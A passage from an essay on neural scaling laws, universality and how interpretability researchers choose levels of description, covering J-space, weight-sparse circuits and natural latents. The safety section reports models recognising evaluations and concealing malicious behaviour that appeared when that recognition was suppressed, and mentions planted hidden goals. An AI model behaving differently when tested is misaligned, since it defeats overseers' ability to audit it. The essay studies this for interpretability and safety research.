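where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The floor $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list the fitted constants as $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should then have a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.08 comes from its limited size and 0.16 from its limited data.

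Training takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations. If engineers choose the $N$ and $D$ that minimize the loss for each $C$, the part of the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma = ab/(a+b) \approx 0.154$.

Even the form of the law is uncertain, and an exponent means little until researchers agree on the formula it belongs to. *ArchSpace* (2026) compared this sum with a formula in which the effects of parameters and data interact. The formula with the interaction matched the measured losses more closely, both in the paper's own experiments and in earlier ones.

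Changing the prefactor has a very different effect from changing the exponent. The table shows how much of the original loss above the floor remains as scale increases, for two exponents and for the first exponent with a 10% lower prefactor.

| Increase in scale | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.06 | Exponent 0.05, lower prefactor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 89% | 87% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 66% | 64% |
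| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 44% | 45% |

The lower prefactor gives a 10% advantage at every scale. The higher exponent gives no advantage at first, but it gives the larger one after scale has increased by a factor of about 38,000.

Over a short range it is hard to tell the two exponents apart. Suppose the floor is 1.9 and the loss starts at 2.9. After a tenfold increase in scale, the predictions are 2.79 and 2.77, a difference of less than 1%. An error in the floor can hide the difference altogether. If the true loss above the floor is $R$ and a researcher sets the floor too low by $\delta$, the exponent will appear to be

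$$\gamma\,\frac{R}{R + \delta}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, a true exponent of 0.06 looks like 0.05. The published floors that Gundlach and colleagues collect range from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of that spread reflects real differences between datasets.

### Does architecture change the exponent?

Most of the early evidence suggested that architecture affects only the prefactor. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) among the studies that found little change in exponents across architectures. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a transformer's shape, such as its ratio of width to depth, had little effect on its loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* suggests that this is because the loss is nearly flat around the best shape. For the Chinchilla models, it puts the best ratio of width to depth at about 64 and estimates that any ratio from 20 to 180 increases the part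 of the loss above the floor by at most about 5%.

Gundlach and colleagues tested a broader set of changes. They compared a modern transformer with an older design that lacked later improvements to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The compute exponents were 0.093 and 0.089. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

Their comparison with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier tokens forward, gave a different result. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that transformers improve faster with size than LSTMs do because they make better use of long contexts.

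Some recurrent networks may still belong to the same class as transformers. The results of *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) suggest that the best transformers and xLSTMs, a newer recurrent design, for each compute budget follow a single relationship between performance and model size.

More recent work found smaller differences within the transformer family. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tuned each design separately and measured how much compute a standard transformer needed to match it. Making the transformer deeper for its width gave a constant advantage of about 1.08 times, which is a change in the prefactor. When the design also copied some of its layers partway through training, the advantage grew from 1.30 times at $10^{18}$ operations to 1.55 times at $10^{20}$.

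A growing advantage implies a higher exponent. If the two exponents are $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$, the advantage grows as $C^{\,1-\gamma/\gamma'}$, so these figures imply that $\gamma'$ is only about 4% larger than $\gamma$, compared with a 39% difference for the LSTM and the transformer.

Poor tuning can hide an effect this small. One of the designs that Chen and colleagues tested normalises the residual stream between groups of layers and adds an early representation back in. Its higher exponent disappeared when they trained it with the standard transformer's settings. Earlier researchers may have missed real differences in the same way. The LSTM's low exponent might also be partly due to tuning, since Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied LSTM scaling less thoroughly than transformer scaling. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and extrapolation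 magnifies small errors in the exponents. They estimate that the improvements they considered made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. When they varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

Different exponents don't by themselves refute universality, because the physicist's version allows for many universality classes. LSTMs and transformers could belong to different classes, as two- and three-dimensional magnets do. But physicists can say in advance that dimension matters and the shape of the molecules doesn't. Assigning a network to a new class only after measuring a different exponent doesn't explain why the exponent differs.

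### What might fix the exponent?

In one group of theories, the exponent depends on the dataset but not on the architecture. Suppose the data vary in $d$ independent ways, so that they lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold. Suppose also that a network with $N$ parameters divides this manifold into about $N$ cells and fits a simple function in each. The width of a cell is then proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If the loss grows as the $k$th power of that width, it falls as $N^{-k/d}$, so the exponent $k/d$ is smaller for data that vary in more ways.

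*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes how Bahri and colleagues relate this picture to the spectra of kernels, the tables of similarities between examples. If the $k$th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$ and a network of width $m$ learns the $m$ largest modes, the loss comes from the remaining modes and falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. The spectrum $k^{-1.5}$ considered earlier is an example. Its lack of a gap, which left it without a natural cutoff, also produces the power law. If there were a gap after the tenth mode, the loss would drop sharply at a width of ten and then barely change.

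Maloney, Roberts and Sully made this idea exact in a solvable model, and Zhang extended their solution in *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories*. A "teacher" labels each input by a random linear rule. A "student" turns the inputs into $N$ random features and learns only how to weight them, using $T$ examples. The inputs have a power-law spectrum whose exponent sets the exponent of the loss. When $T$ is fixed and the penalty on large weights is optimal, the student's loss falls as a power law in $N$ while $N$ is smaller than $T$, then levels off. Exchanging $N$ and $T$ leaves the loss unchanged.

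Zhang's method is close to what a physicist would want. The loss depends on the student's random weights only through the features they produce, so he can average over the weights and calculate with features alone. He has properly derived that the individual weights don't matter. But the derivation applies to a student that never learns its features, and *Neural Scaling Universality* objects that nobody has firmly connected such models to the training of real language models.

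Liu and colleagues offer a theory in which the data matter much less. They used a version of the toy network that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition, and varied superposition by changing how strongly training shrinks or enlarges the weights. With weak superposition, the network represented the most common features and ignored the rest. Its loss then depended on how common the ignored features were, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

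With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and most of the loss came from interference. When many directions share $m$ dimensions as evenly as possible, their squared overlaps are about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for feature frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law or along a straight line. If frequencies fall as $1/i^{\alpha}$, where $i$ is a feature's rank, the exponent in the experiments was roughly

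$$\max\{1,\ 2(\alpha - 1)\}.$$

It stays at 1 until $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5, when rare features with large overlaps start to dominate the loss.

To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. Token frequencies have an $\alpha$ close to 1, which predicts an exponent of 1 under strong superposition and almost no improvement with width under weak superposition. In four families of open language models, the fitted exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$. This result is strong evidence against weak superposition, though the exponent is more than two standard errors below 1. Liu and colleagues did not solve their toy model rigorously, and it leaves out the transformer's layers.

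*Neural Scaling Universality*, by Liu and Gore, combines this result with two others to claim explicitly that current language models form a universality class. It attributes a loss term proportional to $1/\text{depth}$ to layers that average out one another's errors. It attributes another term, which falls as the inverse cube root of training time, to the softmax function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. If width and depth grow in proportion, $N$ grows as the cube of the width, so the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as $N^{-1/3}$. When compute is split optimally between model size and training time, these terms together fall as compute to the power $-1/6$.

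The fits are encouraging. When the researchers let the time exponent vary for four models in the Pythia family, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37, though the paper says the hypothesis needs further verification. It also predicts that changes such as looping a transformer's layers will alter the coefficients but not the exponents, as long as the underlying mechanisms stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that looping alone didn't improve the exponent, which is consistent with this prediction. But they also found that growing the model during training did improve it, which is harder to reconcile with the claim.

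Researchers could help decide between these theories by training one architecture on several artificial languages that differ only in how steeply word frequencies fall. If the data's spectrum sets the exponent, the exponent should change from language to language. If strong superposition sets it, the exponent for width should stay near 1 until the frequencies become very uneven.

### Training curves that collapse onto one another

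When physicists rescale measurements from different fluids by each fluid's critical values, the points fall close to a single curve. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in neural network training. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on small images and on chess games, giving each model roughly the best amount of training for its size. For each run, they took the loss above the floor, divided it by its value at the end of training, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. Models of different sizes followed almost the same curve.

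Most of this follows from the scaling law. Write the loss above the floor as $A/N^a + B/D^b$, where $D$ now counts the tokens seen so far. At the best stopping point for each size, the second term is $a/b$ times the first. Dividing by the final loss then gives

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-b} + 1}{r + 1}, \qquad r = \frac{a}{b}.$$

The result does not depend on model size or on either prefactor. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1/3, every model's loss above the floor should be 1.5 times its final value when the model is one-eighth of the way through training.

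This formula applies to a constant learning rate. Schedules that lower the rate during training gave different curves, but models of different sizes still collapsed onto a single curve under each schedule. Towards the end of training, their curves agreed more closely than repeated runs of a single model normally would, because dividing each run by its own final loss cancels much of the random variation. The curves separated when the researchers scaled the learning rate or the amount of data badly, so engineers can use collapse to check whether they are scaling a model correctly.

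The collapse among neural networks is weaker evidence for universality than the collapse among fluids, because the fluids that share a curve are different substances, whereas the networks in each collapse were larger and smaller versions of one design, trained on one dataset with one schedule. Qiu and colleagues also assume the power laws, so their derivation can't explain where the exponents come from. They suggest that researchers might instead start from collapse and look for principles that explain the power laws, as the renormalisation group did in physics.

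The method could still provide a good test of whether two architectures have the same exponents, because the prefactors cancel. If the exponents match, the two curves should coincide when the architectures train at a constant learning rate, no matter how much more efficient one is.

### The missing derivation

For water and magnets, one calculation gives the exponent, identifies the details that don't affect it and predicts how quickly their influence fades. No calculation does all three for language models. Zhang shows that individual weights are irrelevant, but only for a student network with fixed features. The geometry of overlapping directions explains why many feature frequencies give the same exponent, but only if a transformer's loss comes mainly from these overlaps.

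Small discrepancies are hard to interpret without a prediction of how fast the omitted details fade. A physicist who measured an exponent 4% too high could calculate whether irrelevant parameters would produce an error of that size at that temperature. A defender of *Neural Scaling Universality* could say that Chen's models were too small to show their final exponent, but nobody can currently check this.

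The measured exponents don't yet agree well enough to test a universal value precisely. Gundlach and colleagues report compute exponents for transformers of 0.093 in their own work, 0.092 to 0.106 in another study and 0.154 for Chinchilla, noting that Chinchilla used a different tokeniser and different data. The proposed universal value is 0.167. Liu and Gore suggest that data-dependent theories may describe early training and the universal exponents later training. That could be right, but it makes the universal theory harder to refute unless someone can predict when the change should occur.

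Matching exponents wouldn't establish the mechanism either. Liu and colleagues mention another toy model that predicts a loss proportional to $1/\text{width}$, in which many parameters perform the same task with independent errors that average out. A measured exponent of 1 could therefore come from either interference between features or this averaging across redundant parameters.

### What a shared curve would imply about the inside of a network

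If someone found the missing derivation, the scaling law would be an effective theory of pretraining that predicts the loss from parameters, data and compute. Scaling laws already predict loss well. Chen and colleagues fitted one to runs of up to about $10^{20}$ operations and used it to predict the loss of a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the compute of the largest run. The prediction was too high by only 0.03.

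A derivation that many mechanisms give the same curve would support a level of description above the mechanism, but it wouldn't favour neurons, features or circuits as the right level below it. It would imply that we can't infer from the curve which mechanism a particular network uses. For example, interference and averaging may predict the same loss at every width but different results from an ablation, since removing one of many redundant parts should do little harm.

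The loss also averages over a great many behaviours, and the 100 copies of BERT behaved differently despite having nearly equal scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in how well they reason or respond to reinforcement learning.

An exponent can still rule out some accounts of a network's internals. If Liu and colleagues are right that weak superposition would make the loss almost independent of width, the measured exponent of 0.91 counts against the idea that language models give each common token its own dimension and ignore the rest. But this evidence only distinguishes weak from strong superposition, because networks with strong superposition have the same exponent whichever features they have and however they connect them.

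## How should interpretability researchers choose a level?

A scaling law predicts a model's loss without identifying its mechanisms, so researchers who want to monitor or repair a particular model have to choose a level of description themselves. They use at least four strategies, each based on a different assumption about levels.

### Looking for one basis

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues set out a programme for understanding networks from the bottom up. It treats features as the fundamental unit and, as He et al. note, also assumes that different models share the same features and circuits. If this is right, a researcher who found the features could read the whole network through the connections between them, much as a programmer reads source code.

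*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The later steps depend on finding good parts, and the architecture doesn't provide them. Attention heads can be as polysemantic as neurons, and some representations may span several layers.

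People also have to be able to understand the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some class of "explanatory complexity", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave undefined. They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing for it.

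"Alien concepts", which a model relies on but nobody can translate into human terms, would be evidence against the programme, and a model that depended on many of them would defeat it. But it would be hard to show that a concept is alien rather than unfamiliar. For example, researchers understood only in retrospect how a small transformer used trigonometry to do modular addition. Until someone defines the complexity class, a defender can also say that a troublesome model falls outside it.

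Explanatory optimism doesn't imply that a single basis exists, since people might understand a network completely through a dozen overlapping descriptions. The programme also needs one set of variables that is both complete and simple enough to read. Interference weights cast doubt on whether the transcoder features of one tiny transformer are such a set. If every basis researchers tried were equally dense or left out important behaviour, that would count against the whole programme.

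### Starting from concepts

Other researchers work from the top down. He et al. give Marr's example that to understand bird flight, we should start with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers. They add that nobody could discover the rules of flocking by examining one bird, because a rule such as "steer towards the average heading of your neighbours" concerns the group.

In representation engineering, Zou and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to networks by starting with a concept such as honesty and then looking for its direction in the activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticize mechanistic interpretability as reductionist. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, arguing that mechanistic explanations can apply at many levels and needn't treat the lowest as the most real.

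The top-down strategy assumes that the chosen concept is a variable the model uses, and that finer details make little difference once we know its value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three criteria, due to Jacqueline Harding, that help test the first assumption. The activations must carry information about the concept. Removing that information must harm the model's performance on tasks that need it. And inserting the information where it doesn't belong must make the model more likely to treat an input as an example of the concept. A direction that meets only the first criterion may correlate with the concept without the model using it.

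Even a direction that meets all three could omit something important. Suppose an honesty direction has the same value for two sets of answers, but one set is full of lies because of a difference between circuits. That direction's value would then be the wrong variable for predicting lies.

### Different levels for different questions

In 2024, He and colleagues argued that researchers need all of Marr's levels, using deception as their example. At the computational level, researchers would ask what purpose deception serves and what counts as lying for an AI system. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, they would look for the layers, units and attention heads that do this. He and colleagues judged that most research until then had focused on the implementation level.

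Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition. For example, the firing of a brain cell can be a simple step in one mechanism and also the product of a smaller one, the opening of ion channels. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's real structure. This contrast seems too sharp, because a decomposition could hardly predict the results of many new interventions without matching something in the network. But several decompositions could each match a different part of the structure, so this objection doesn't rule out their pluralism.

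Pluralism assumes that no level is best for every purpose and that the answers at different levels are compatible. A set of variables that worked better than any other for prediction, control and detecting deception would count against it. So would two well-tested levels that persistently gave incompatible predictions for the same experiment. Its practical weakness is that it doesn't tell researchers which level will suit a new question.

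### Judging methods by results

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers judge methods by their results on practical tasks. By this standard, a team that wants to catch harmful requests should use a simple probe if it catches more of them than a circuit analysis does. The team doesn't need to decide whether the probe's direction is a true unit of the network.

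This strategy still assumes that the level that works best on tasks researchers can score will also work on tasks they can't. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and check which methods find it, but when a goal arises by accident, nobody knows the right answer to check against. If the methods best at finding planted goals are poor at finding accidental ones, the scores will be misleading.

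Researchers also have to choose how to score a description. Vaintrob claims that we can interpret a network only at a given precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, crediting Nora Belrose, add that we need a metric to define precision. A description chosen because it predicts average loss may predict rare refusals poorly.

### Training a network to have a readable level

Researchers can also try to make a good level instead of finding one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

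They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average activation. The nodes were neurons, attention channels, and points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. At a loss of 0.15, the typical probability of the right answer is about 86%. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

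The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues removed only the nodes in their circuits from the network, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

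A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar capability, both in training and in use. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a more capable model. Gao and colleagues still don't expect such models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

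A readable circuit in a sparse model is direct evidence only about that model. To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results are preliminary, but the approach needs this kind of evidence if it is to explain the models people use.

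### Do the extracted circuits match the model?

A researcher later repeated the main experiment with short stories instead of code and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But small circuits that performed well did not always reflect what the full model was doing.

One test of pruning used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, in places where a pronoun belonged. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense rule would not have helped the full model predict its training text, so pruning probably assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

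Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names are male or both are female. The full model completed 81% of these sentences correctly, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always got these sentences wrong.

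The internal parts had changed roles too. One node responded to female names in the pruned circuit but to male names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head that originally attended to the earlier name now spread its attention evenly over the sentence.

These failures count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues say that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A stricter test would remove the supposedly irrelevant nodes in varied combinations, as in parameter decomposition. A circuit that works only when all of these nodes are fixed at once may depend on their effects cancelling out.

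### A candidate level above features

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a different privileged set of variables, consisting of concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They find these concepts by measuring how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. They then average over many positions and a thousand prompts:

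$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer.

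Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

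They also tested whether the J-space was special or just one of several places where the concept appeared. For each intermediate concept, they found a direction by a separate method, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space held only about 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Prompts with the intended new answer |
|---|---:|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
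| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

So most of the remainder's effect depended on changes it caused in the J-space. This is close to the screening off that Knox requires of a level, because once the J-space values are fixed, the rest of the concept's representation makes little difference to the answer.

The result doesn't extend to everything the model does. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, its answers to questions about the language changed. For example, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Anthropic also reports that Claude still interacted normally when researchers prevented it from using the J-space, but lost its "higher-order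 cognitive functions".

### Is the J-space closed?

These interventions test whether the J-space carries a concept's influence on an answer. To test closure, researchers would have to predict the J-space at a later layer from the J-space at an earlier one, then check whether the rest of the activations improved the prediction.

The evidence suggests that researchers who studied only the J-space would miss some of the model's computation. In one experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right place, but no character count appeared in the J-space. When the prompt asked for the line's length, the number did appear there, and swapping it changed the answer. The model must have computed the number from information outside the J-space, so someone who knew only the J-space's earlier contents could not have predicted it. The J-space directions are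 also mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, so the first readable contents must come from elsewhere.

The J-space is therefore like motor cortex activity that signals from the arm keep changing. Its variables may be the right ones for explaining a particular piece of reasoning, but they don't form a self-contained account of the network. It also isn't strictly a level above features, because it is a selection of directions, not a coarse-graining of all of them.

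Single words may not be the best variables for describing the workspace's contents. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that many of the 25 or so active words are redundant. Later analyses suggested that the workspace holds about six coherent ideas at a time. The same commentary includes a partial replication by Nanda on a model with public weights, so the findings don't depend entirely on Claude.

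### Why safety requires more than average accuracy

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". That is a much higher standard than being right on average. Suppose a description predicts a model's score for some dangerous action, and the model acts only if the score passes a threshold. Let $r$ be the error in the predicted score, with a root-mean-square size of $\varepsilon$. If the description always puts the score at least $m$ below the threshold, the average error guarantees only that

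$$\Pr(|r| \geq m) \leq \frac{\varepsilon^2}{m^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, the model could still take the action on up to 1% of inputs. The true rate might be zero, but the average error can't show that. To rule the action out, an auditor needs to know that $|r|$ is below $m$ on every input the model might receive. The error budgets borrowed from renormalisation are meant to provide such bounds.

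Testing more inputs gives only limited assurance. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failures, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. An attacker will choose inputs differently, and a model that can detect tests may behave differently when it is not being tested.

It is easier to establish that a mechanism is present than that it is absent, as work on the J-space shows. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared there when a model was being evaluated. Suppressing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This is good evidence that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. But if no such words had appeared, the model might still have recognised the test. The recognition might not correspond to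 a single token, or it might affect behaviour without entering the J-space, as the line length did.

Many safety tasks don't need a guarantee. A monitor that catches most dangerous requests is useful if other safeguards may catch the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that less precise explanations may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. A developer who claims that a model contains no mechanism for sabotage needs a much more complete description, because whatever it leaves out could contain such a mechanism.

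### One audit question at two levels

Suppose an auditor asks whether one of the sparse models always closes nested lists correctly. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. At the level of the function, the auditor can test the model's outputs. If all the test lists are short, the model may well pass, and the auditor may conclude that it has learned to count brackets.

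The circuit that Gao and colleagues extracted leads to a different answer. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for two closing brackets. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 80 give only 0.025. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a simple list with too many.

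Both predictions were right, and the full model failed on long lists, as the pruned one did. The circuit was therefore a better guide than tests on short lists, and the auditor now knows that the answer to the original question is no.

Suppose the developers then fix both problems and ask the auditor to certify that no other input causes an error. A circuit as simple as this one would not be enough. The simplified account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons from the fuller circuit, along with their 1,217 connections to each other and to the rest of the network. The auditor would need to bound the effect of those parts, and of everything else outside the circuit, on every list the model might have to close.

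## Do privileged levels in networks support the natural abstraction hypothesis?

Networks would be easier to audit if they used variables that people already use to describe the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, gives a reason to expect that they do. It claims that the world has low-dimensional summaries of the information that is relevant far away, that a wide variety of learners find these summaries, and that the summaries match the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

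Someone standing a metre from a spinning gear can learn almost nothing about the movements of its individual atoms, because noise obscures them. But the speed of rotation affects everything the gear drives, and one can work it out from any small patch of the metal. An engineer and a robot would both benefit from tracking it.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have made part of this precise. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over the parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ of a system if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires the parts to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

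$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires each part to determine $\Lambda$ by itself. In the approximate version, the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ that remains once we know any one part must be at most some small $\epsilon$. A weaker form requires only that we can still recover $\Lambda$ after leaving out any one part. With two parts, the two forms are the same.

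Suppose someone flips a biased coin in three runs of 1,000 flips, and its chance of landing heads is 0.7. The runs are the parts and the bias is the latent. If we don't know the bias, we can learn a lot about one run from another, since 712 heads in the first makes 700 in the second far more likely than 300. Once we know the bias, the first run no longer helps us predict the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

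It meets the redundancy condition approximately. An estimate from one run has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145,$$

so any single run will usually give the bias to within 0.03. If we leave out one run, the other two together give it to within about 0.02.

A latent can easily meet one condition without the other. Given a complete record of all 3,000 flips, the runs are independent because there is nothing left to learn, but no single run contains that record. A latent that always equals 7 can be recovered from any run, but it doesn't explain why the runs resemble one another.

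Even here, we have to choose a precision for the bias. Its exact value has infinitely many decimal places, which no finite run can determine, so we must round it to keep the remaining entropy small. The runs then share a little information about the digits we dropped, so they are no longer quite independent given the rounded bias. We also have to choose the parts. If every flip is a separate part, the bias fails the redundancy condition badly, since one head is compatible with almost any bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

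Their physical example is a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable chunk of it gives almost the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent.

This is a different standard from closure. In the tank of gas described earlier, you can estimate the temperature from any chunk of the gas, but its next value also depends on the room. By contrast, you can predict the future position and velocity of a clock's pendulum from their current values, but hardly anything else in the room carries information about them.

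### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on how to separate two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. Each has a latent that makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, but the latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

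If Alice's latent is natural, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, so they share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's latent too. For the converse, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent can then be a function of his only if $X_1$ determines it. By the same reasoning, $X_2$ must determine it too, so her latent must be redundant. If both agents have natural latents, each can translate the other's.

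If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In one example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped in two runs of 1,000, and the variable of interest is whether most flips in the first run were heads. Seeing the second run leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

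A natural latent doesn't always exist, so Alice may have nothing to translate. Bob's latent may also contain far more than hers. For example, he could describe a chunk of gas by the position and velocity of every molecule. We could then calculate the temperature from his description, even though he has no variable for it.

### Variables in the world and units in the network

The claim that the world has privileged variables is different from the claim that a network's internals have a privileged level, though people often conflate them. A network could track a natural variable without having a recognisable unit dedicated to it.

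Let $m$ be 1 if heads were in the majority and 0 otherwise. Suppose one neuron in a network stores a random-looking bit $r$, perhaps taken from an irrelevant detail of the input, and a second neuron stores 1 if $m$ and $r$ differ and 0 if they match. If $r$ is 0 half the time, each neuron alone is unrelated to $m$. No direction in the space of the two neurons separates $m = 0$ from $m = 1$ either, because this is the XOR problem again. But if the neurons' values are $n_1$ and $n_2$, then $m = |n_1 - n_2|$, which the next layer's ReLU neurons can easily compute. A researcher who examined only neurons and directions at the first layer would conclude that the network had lost the information about the majority.

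That example is contrived, but Shai and colleagues found a milder case in a trained transformer. The belief states of one process appeared clearly only when the researchers combined activations from every layer.

A unit with a single clear meaning can also represent something that is not a natural abstraction. Someone could train a network to report whether the number of heads in the first run is odd or even, and one neuron might come to represent this perfectly. Removing that neuron would ruin the network's answers. But with a bias of 0.7, the number of heads in a run of 1,000 flips is as likely to be odd as even, and the other runs give no information about which it was, so someone who saw only those runs would have no use for the variable.

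Finding a privileged level inside a network wouldn't by itself show that the level's variables are natural, and failing to find one wouldn't show that the world lacks natural variables. Evidence that different networks learn similar things is more relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

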